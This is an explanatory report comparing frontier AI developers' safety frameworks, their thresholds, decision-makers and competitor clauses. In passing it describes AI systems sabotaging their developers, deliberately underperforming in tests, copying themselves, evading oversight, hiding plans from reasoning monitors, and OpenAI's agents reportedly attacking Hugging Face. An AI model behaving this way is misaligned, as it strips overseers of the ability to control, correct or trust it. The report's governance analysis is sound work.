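# Safety frameworks published by frontier AI developers: what they promise, who can enforce them, and how far practice matches

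## What a frontier safety framework is and how it came about

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, which safeguards it will apply, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents in 2023 as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since begun to require them.

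A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by several dozen mostly Chinese companies and institutes, likewise defines frontier AI by what it can do. It sets no threshold for computing power because the boundary moves as the technology advances.

### How a single commitment works

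Most frameworks rest on conditional promises of the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten its security, control how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time.

The "if" half is a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" half lists those safeguards, which can be any measures that lower the risk from the model, such as filtering its answers, monitoring accounts, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

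METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the biological case in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal from which the frameworks descend. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, its developer would need to stop every user, including its own staff, from getting that help, whether by training the model to refuse, by monitoring or by restricting access. It would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without monitoring. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to guard them as well as it could and build no further models with that ability until its security was strong enough.

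All of this depends on knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold. To find out, the developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it might cause harm. If the testers fail to draw out what the model can do, it can cross the threshold without triggering the measures the developer promised. Anthropic (2023) tried to guard against this in its first policy by counting both what a model could already do and what it could do after extra training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

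Thresholds also differ in how much judgement they leave to the company. In that same policy, Anthropic set one threshold as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks related to a model copying itself and surviving on its own. The threshold for misuse was whether access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. Anyone with the tasks and the model could check whether the first threshold had been met, but the second requires a judgement that so far has been made by someone who works for the company. Frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, whereas aviation and nuclear power do.

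In practice, developers have often applied a looser condition than "the model can do X". During 2025, several announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is the safer choice, but it leaves the public unsure whether a model had the ability.

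The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model that also describes its safeguards. The system card is the company's own account of what it did to meet the commitments in its framework.

### From a proposal to a common practice

METR, then under the name ARC Evals, developed the idea with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and advised several companies on it during 2023. METR's definition of a responsible scaling policy had two parts. The policy would specify what level of AI capability a developer could handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable until those protections improved. METR wanted five components:

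- limits, the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections, the current measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedure for catching warning signs early;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders could verify that the company was doing what it had written.

The case for the idea was partly political. METR hoped it would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a company bound by such a policy would halt development if dangerous abilities appeared and continue otherwise. METR said this would work only if the evaluations were accurate enough. It also acknowledged that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms.

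METR also saw the risk that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it allowed an exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other means of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Competitor clauses like this one, which make a commitment depend on what other developers do, have been in the design from the start.

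METR called the policies a first step, expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and wrote that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". It edited the paragraph containing that statement in October 2023, after readers worried that the original would suggest the policies were meant to replace regulation. METR hoped that companies would try things out quickly, outsiders would criticise the results, and regulators could later draw on tested practices and the people who had run them.

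Anthropic published first, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page went up. It credits the Alignment Research Center with the initial suggestion and describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0 covered catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter security and deployment requirements at each higher level. Anthropic's central promise was to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements.

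In a footnote to that first version, Anthropic said it measured risk against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI systems, a choice that is relevant to later disputes. Anthropic could lower a level if defences improved, but not because other companies' language models were already dangerous. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic also defined only the safety levels it thought were near, promised to define the next one before it needed it, and expected to revise the text. METR's index lists nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them since February 2026, so any statement about what the policy requires needs to specify the version.

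The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

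*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the risk left after safeguards stayed below the threshold. If no safeguard could reduce the risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

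That last clause is strong and got the headlines, but the terms around it matter as much. Each company sets the threshold and assesses the residual risk itself, with input from governments and outside evaluators "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they published their reasons. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

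Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the number was still twelve that December. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counts neither. The remaining six had published nothing of the kind, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories.

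For its December 2025 edition METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will keep the weights from thieves | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back | 9 |
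| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not understate the model's abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the framework, inside or outside | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies explained how they may change their framework, but only eight said when they would stop building a model. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, although all twelve had signed a commitment not to develop a model in the extreme case. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence counts the same as a precise procedure.

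California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers. The prospect of these rules seems to have prompted companies to act. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, still found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

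### Wording, enforcement and working controls

Arguments about safety frameworks often mix up three questions: what a document says, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether the controls it describes exist and work. Each question needs different evidence, as the biological weapons commitment shows. The framework's text shows whether a company has promised to monitor for weapons queries, and whether that promise is qualified by words such as "may" and "as appropriate". Statutes, contracts and regulators determine whether anyone could make the company keep the promise. Tests and incidents provide evidence of whether the monitor catches the queries.

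What a framework promises, who can enforce it, and how far practice matches it are largely separate questions. A company can make a precise promise that would never come before a court. A legislature can make a framework binding and then find its wording too vague for the company to violate. A filter can also work well for years without appearing in any framework, which leaves the company free to switch it off.

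There is more evidence on the wording than on the rest because the documents are public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain. It adds that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audit exists. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept previous voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks also promise weight security. The low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding details or neglecting security.

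### Two senses of intellectual property

When a safety framework mentions intellectual property, it nearly always means the developer's own secrets. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would treat model weights "as core intellectual property" in its defences against hackers and disloyal staff, and it planned to restrict internal access to its training techniques at its next safety level. The Seoul signatories likewise agreed to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Protecting weights serves both commercial interest and public safety, because a thief would get a valuable and possibly dangerous model that the developer could no longer monitor.

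The other sense concerns other people's works. Developers train models on very large collections of text, images and code, much of it under copyright, and a model may later reproduce passages from them. The developer may then be infringing the copyright of a novelist, a newspaper or a programmer.

Safety frameworks largely leave out copyright. In METR's comparison of twelve companies, the risks covered range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to manipulation and unlawful discrimination, but no company lists copyright infringement. Under the Seoul text, frameworks were to be "focused on severe risks", and copyright infringement is not that kind of risk. The EU's code also puts copyright in a separate part from safety and security. What a developer says about copyright therefore tends to be in other documents, though the same three questions apply to it.

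The two senses also conflict over disclosure. A developer protects its weights and methods by keeping them secret, and the Seoul commitments let signatories withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm of publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. An author who suspects that a company trained on her book needs some information about what went into the model, which the developer may regard as secret.

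## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to

These three companies make most of their promises about severe risks in four documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to comply with Californian and European law. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

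All four still tie dangerous abilities to safeguards, but the companies now promise different things once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to hold the model back until someone inside the company finds the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic mostly promises to do certain safety work and publish its reasoning, and commits to delaying a model only in particular competitive situations.

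### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table with three columns: a capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do as a company, and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide column if other developers don't, because it fears that if a careful developer stopped, careless ones would set the pace.

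| Threshold | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Keep or improve its current protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: AI that can stand in for the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |
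| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: AI with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research: AI that replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attack testing, and Risk Reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

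Anthropic calls the current protections in the first row ASL-3, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. They include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), vetted access for users who need an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security controls.

The two columns differ more further down the table. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who adapt. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on the five-level scale of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Anthropic does not promise in its own column to reach that level, which should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

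The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It thinks a developer at that stage should be able to argue that no insider, not even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is a set of projects, such as logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for threats, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also says that it alone cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

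The policy relies on a "strong argument" where earlier versions listed specific controls for future safety levels. Anthropic says it found such lists too rigid. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide whose arguments are adequate, though for now Anthropic judges its own.

The table has no row for cyberattacks. This omission is surprising in a policy from July 2026, and it matters a great deal for the hypothetical model at the end of this section.

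### When AI research counts as automated

Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubled rate of progress. In its example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of its models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubled progress means growing about 81 times in a single year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

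The doubling counts only under further conditions:

- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

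In July, Anthropic explained an odd consequence of the last condition. Suppose progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools, and the tools only kept it at its old pace. Research would be dramatically faster than it would be without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It wants to catch the point at which improvements in AI start to speed up further improvement, and progress at a steady pace might just continue at that pace.

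Anthropic has reworded the test twice. In April it explained that readers could take the February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, to mean doubled productivity. In July it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes Anthropic's stock market filings, reports that the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the test allows Anthropic to take its expectations into account.

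The earlier evidence was close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. With a margin that small, whether the threshold was crossed depends heavily on which baseline Anthropic picks. The November decision is even harder to check, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

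Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is met, but the projects in the company column then apply, and the competitor commitments described below may apply too. The competitor commitments cover "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on models it had not yet built, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

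Anthropic has also taken steps that its policy does not require. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Straits Times reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic does, it could drop the waiting period without changing its policy.

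### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic sets out its detailed plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend), safeguards and policy. Its safety policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments". They are public targets against which Anthropic grades itself. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

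Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one completed goal. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The method was to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined by 1 January 2027, and the company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October it announced that an automated system had met the goal, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

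That is a demanding goal with a deadline and a test, although Anthropic designed and graded the test itself. Other goals were easier. By early April, Anthropic had marked as complete the goals of launching its ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention, but neither shows that a safeguard improved. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes the transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as valuable but notes that both "still largely rely on self-reporting".

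Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report covers every public model, any internal model whose misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports, and any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks.

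In each report, Anthropic must estimate the residual risk for each threat, say whether it has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. There is no fixed level of risk at which Anthropic must conclude that the benefits don't justify it.

Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

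If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, it must describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This constrains the two executives, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the role was major. Outside review is required only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or when the Trust requests it.

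### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

The firmest promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, and each depends on what other companies are doing.

Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed until it has one. This applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

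If competitors do have such models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything.

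Neither promise to delay applies in the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

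### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible to qualify. OpenAI puts less well understood risks, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests, into "Research Categories", for which it is still working out threats and tests.

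The categories left out persuasion, which had been in the 2023 version. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, but he finds it unconvincing.

Each tracked category has two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk in place before it releases a model at High, and to have safeguards during development as well for a model at Critical. When it wrote the framework, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, and it promised to halt further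 development until it had.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept residual risk. This leaves the decision with someone who is also responsible for the company's revenue, rather than with the people who know most about the tests. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

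The weak spot in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is how much assurance it requires before OpenAI can call a safeguard sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found the 2025 text better organised than the first version, but noted that its sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance. It argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI could choose to meet it with stronger or weaker evidence.

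A competitor clause loosens the framework further. In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Outsiders would therefore know that OpenAI had used the clause, but they would not necessarily see the assessment behind it.

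OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No new version appears to have come out by early December, which would leave the April 2025 text in force. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the framework, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

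OpenAI's practice has meanwhile moved ahead of its written framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It says it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. These are descriptions of current practice, and until the rewritten framework appears, it is difficult to say how much of this OpenAI regards as binding.

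### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework's threshold for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

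It applies to models that count as frontier models under California's law or as general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Both laws rely on the amount of computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework has no computing-power cut-off. OpenAI applies the assessment to covered models it has released externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around OpenAI's oversight.

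The document covers four risks:

- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary document but has brought it back in its legal one, though without much substance so far. The legal document sets three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release will often work better against manipulation than tests beforehand. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, as well as the loss-of-control tiers, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

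For weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine, or modest help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

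Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong. The framework has no competitor clause. If OpenAI loosened the framework in response to a rival, it would still have to find the risk acceptable under the framework, although it could consider the rival's model in making that judgement.

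### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, revised it in February and September 2025, and may have revised it again since. The framework is based on capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels.

Google DeepMind's misuse levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind therefore treats manipulation as an ability it can test for before release, whereas OpenAI expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring after release.

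Two more levels concern AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it could fully automate the work of a team of Google AI researchers at competitive cost. This is close to Anthropic's test but lacks its worked definition of doubling.

Google DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The company looks for models that understand their own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to get around basic oversight. As a first remedy, it proposes automatically monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This would fail if the model could plan without revealing the plan in that reasoning, a case the company leaves to further research.

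Google DeepMind tests models for warning signs before they reach a critical level. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to that level and writes a response plan. For misuse risks, it also writes a safety case and makes the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels.

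Google DeepMind's framework is vague about who makes decisions. The February 2025 version gave three bodies as examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which body would decide which questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both identify the executive who makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind has no competitor clause as explicit as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But it presents its security levels as recommendations to the whole field, and has argued that one developer's security is worth much less to society if others do not match it. A reader could see this as an early justification for delaying its own security measures until other developers adopt them.

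### The frameworks side by side

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
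| Trigger | Anthropic determines that it has crossed a threshold | High or Critical capability | A new risk tier, or residual risk above the acceptable level | An early warning, then a critical capability level |
| Required action | The company's own plan; delay only in some competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A response plan; for misuse, a safety case before general release |
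| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | OpenAI, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, with board oversight | A Google governance body |
| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the Trust asks | Optional | Optional | Optional |
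| Competitor clause | Yes, three scenarios | Yes, may adjust requirements on four conditions | None | No explicit clause |

### One cyber-capable model under three companies

Suppose each company has trained a model with the same hacking ability. Given ordinary software tools and a one-line instruction, the model finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems and writes working attacks that exploit them. In tests, it breaks into some hardened targets but not others. Each company plans to let its own programmers use the model first and then sell access to the public.

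At Anthropic, the model would cross no threshold by virtue of its hacking ability.

1. **Coverage.** The model could still fall under the misalignment threshold, since a skilled hacker in wide use inside the company would have the means for sabotage. It could fall under the research threshold if it sped up AI development enough. *Left to judgement:* whether serious sabotage is "plausible", and whether to add cyberattacks to the threats Anthropic assesses, because the policy sets only a minimum list.
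2. **Internal use.** Anthropic's programmers can start at once. The company owes the public an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. The danger that a customer might misuse the model for hacking does not start that clock. *Left to judgement:* what counts as "significantly", and when to make the determination.
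3. **Release.** The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases on the basis of the risk assessment, and the next Risk Report must include the model. No specific cyber safeguard has to be in place. *Left to judgement:* which safeguards to apply, and whether the benefits justify the risk.
4. **Competitors.** Both promises to delay apply only to models that cross the research threshold, so no degree of hacking skill could trigger them. *Left to judgement:* whether cyberattacks are among the "prioritized risks" on which Anthropic has promised an effort to match a rival's better safeguard.

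The Responsible Scaling Policy would not oblige Anthropic to restrict the model severely, though Anthropic could still do so. The company deals with other harms through its usage policy, and with statutory definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance frameworks.

OpenAI has a cyber category in both of its documents, and much turns on which level the model reaches.

1. **Coverage.** The Preparedness Framework covers cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework applies too if the model meets the legal definitions, though before release only in part. *Left to judgement:* which internal uses are among the "some cases" that the compliance framework covers.
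2. **Testing.** Automated tests show whether the model may have reached a new tier. If it scores above a level that OpenAI set in advance, the company looks at further evidence, such as attacks by human experts. *Left to judgement:* the conclusion itself, which OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
3. **High or Critical.** At Tier 2 a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and this one clearly can. Tier 3 requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or wholly new attack strategies from a single high-level goal. *Left to judgement:* how many systems are "many", and whether the test targets resemble real ones.
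4. **Safeguards.** At High, OpenAI needs adequate protection before it sells access. At Critical, it needs protection while the model is still in development, so its programmers may have to wait as well. *Left to judgement:* when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, for which OpenAI gives no figure.
5. **Decision.** The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides. *Left to judgement:* whether to follow the advice, and whether the board steps in.
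6. **Competitors.** If a rival has already released a similar model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements under the Preparedness Framework. *Left to judgement:* whether the rival's safeguards are "comparable", and whether the adjustment would meaningfully raise the overall risk.

The third step has now come up in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The first model to get near the higher level was therefore a borderline case. In its compliance framework, OpenAI says it has treated such models as over the threshold in the past, but it does not commit to doing so in the future.

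Google DeepMind would also have to respond to the model's hacking ability, but its text places the main obligation later, at general release.

1. **Early warning.** The model's test results set off an alert, and the company assesses how close it is to the critical level for cyberattacks. *Left to judgement:* where to set the alert, and how near is near.
2. **Critical level.** The model reaches this level if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Break-ins on a test range cannot settle that, because it also depends on who would use the model and how well their targets could defend themselves. *Left to judgement:* the forecast of harm.
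3. **Internal use.** The company draws up a response plan. The safety reviews it added for internal use apply to models that reach the AI research levels, so a model that is only good at hacking could go to its programmers without one. *Left to judgement:* what the plan contains.
4. **Release.** The public gets the model once a governance body accepts the safety case. *Left to judgement:* whether the case is adequate, which body rules on it, and how many selected customers can have the model before its release counts as general.

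## Other developers' frameworks, and how independent graders score them

Nine more companies have published safety frameworks. Meta and xAI both rewrote theirs in 2026, and METR's December 2025 comparison covers the other seven: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Two organisations have graded the frameworks, and neither gave any company high marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a research non-profit. A panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).
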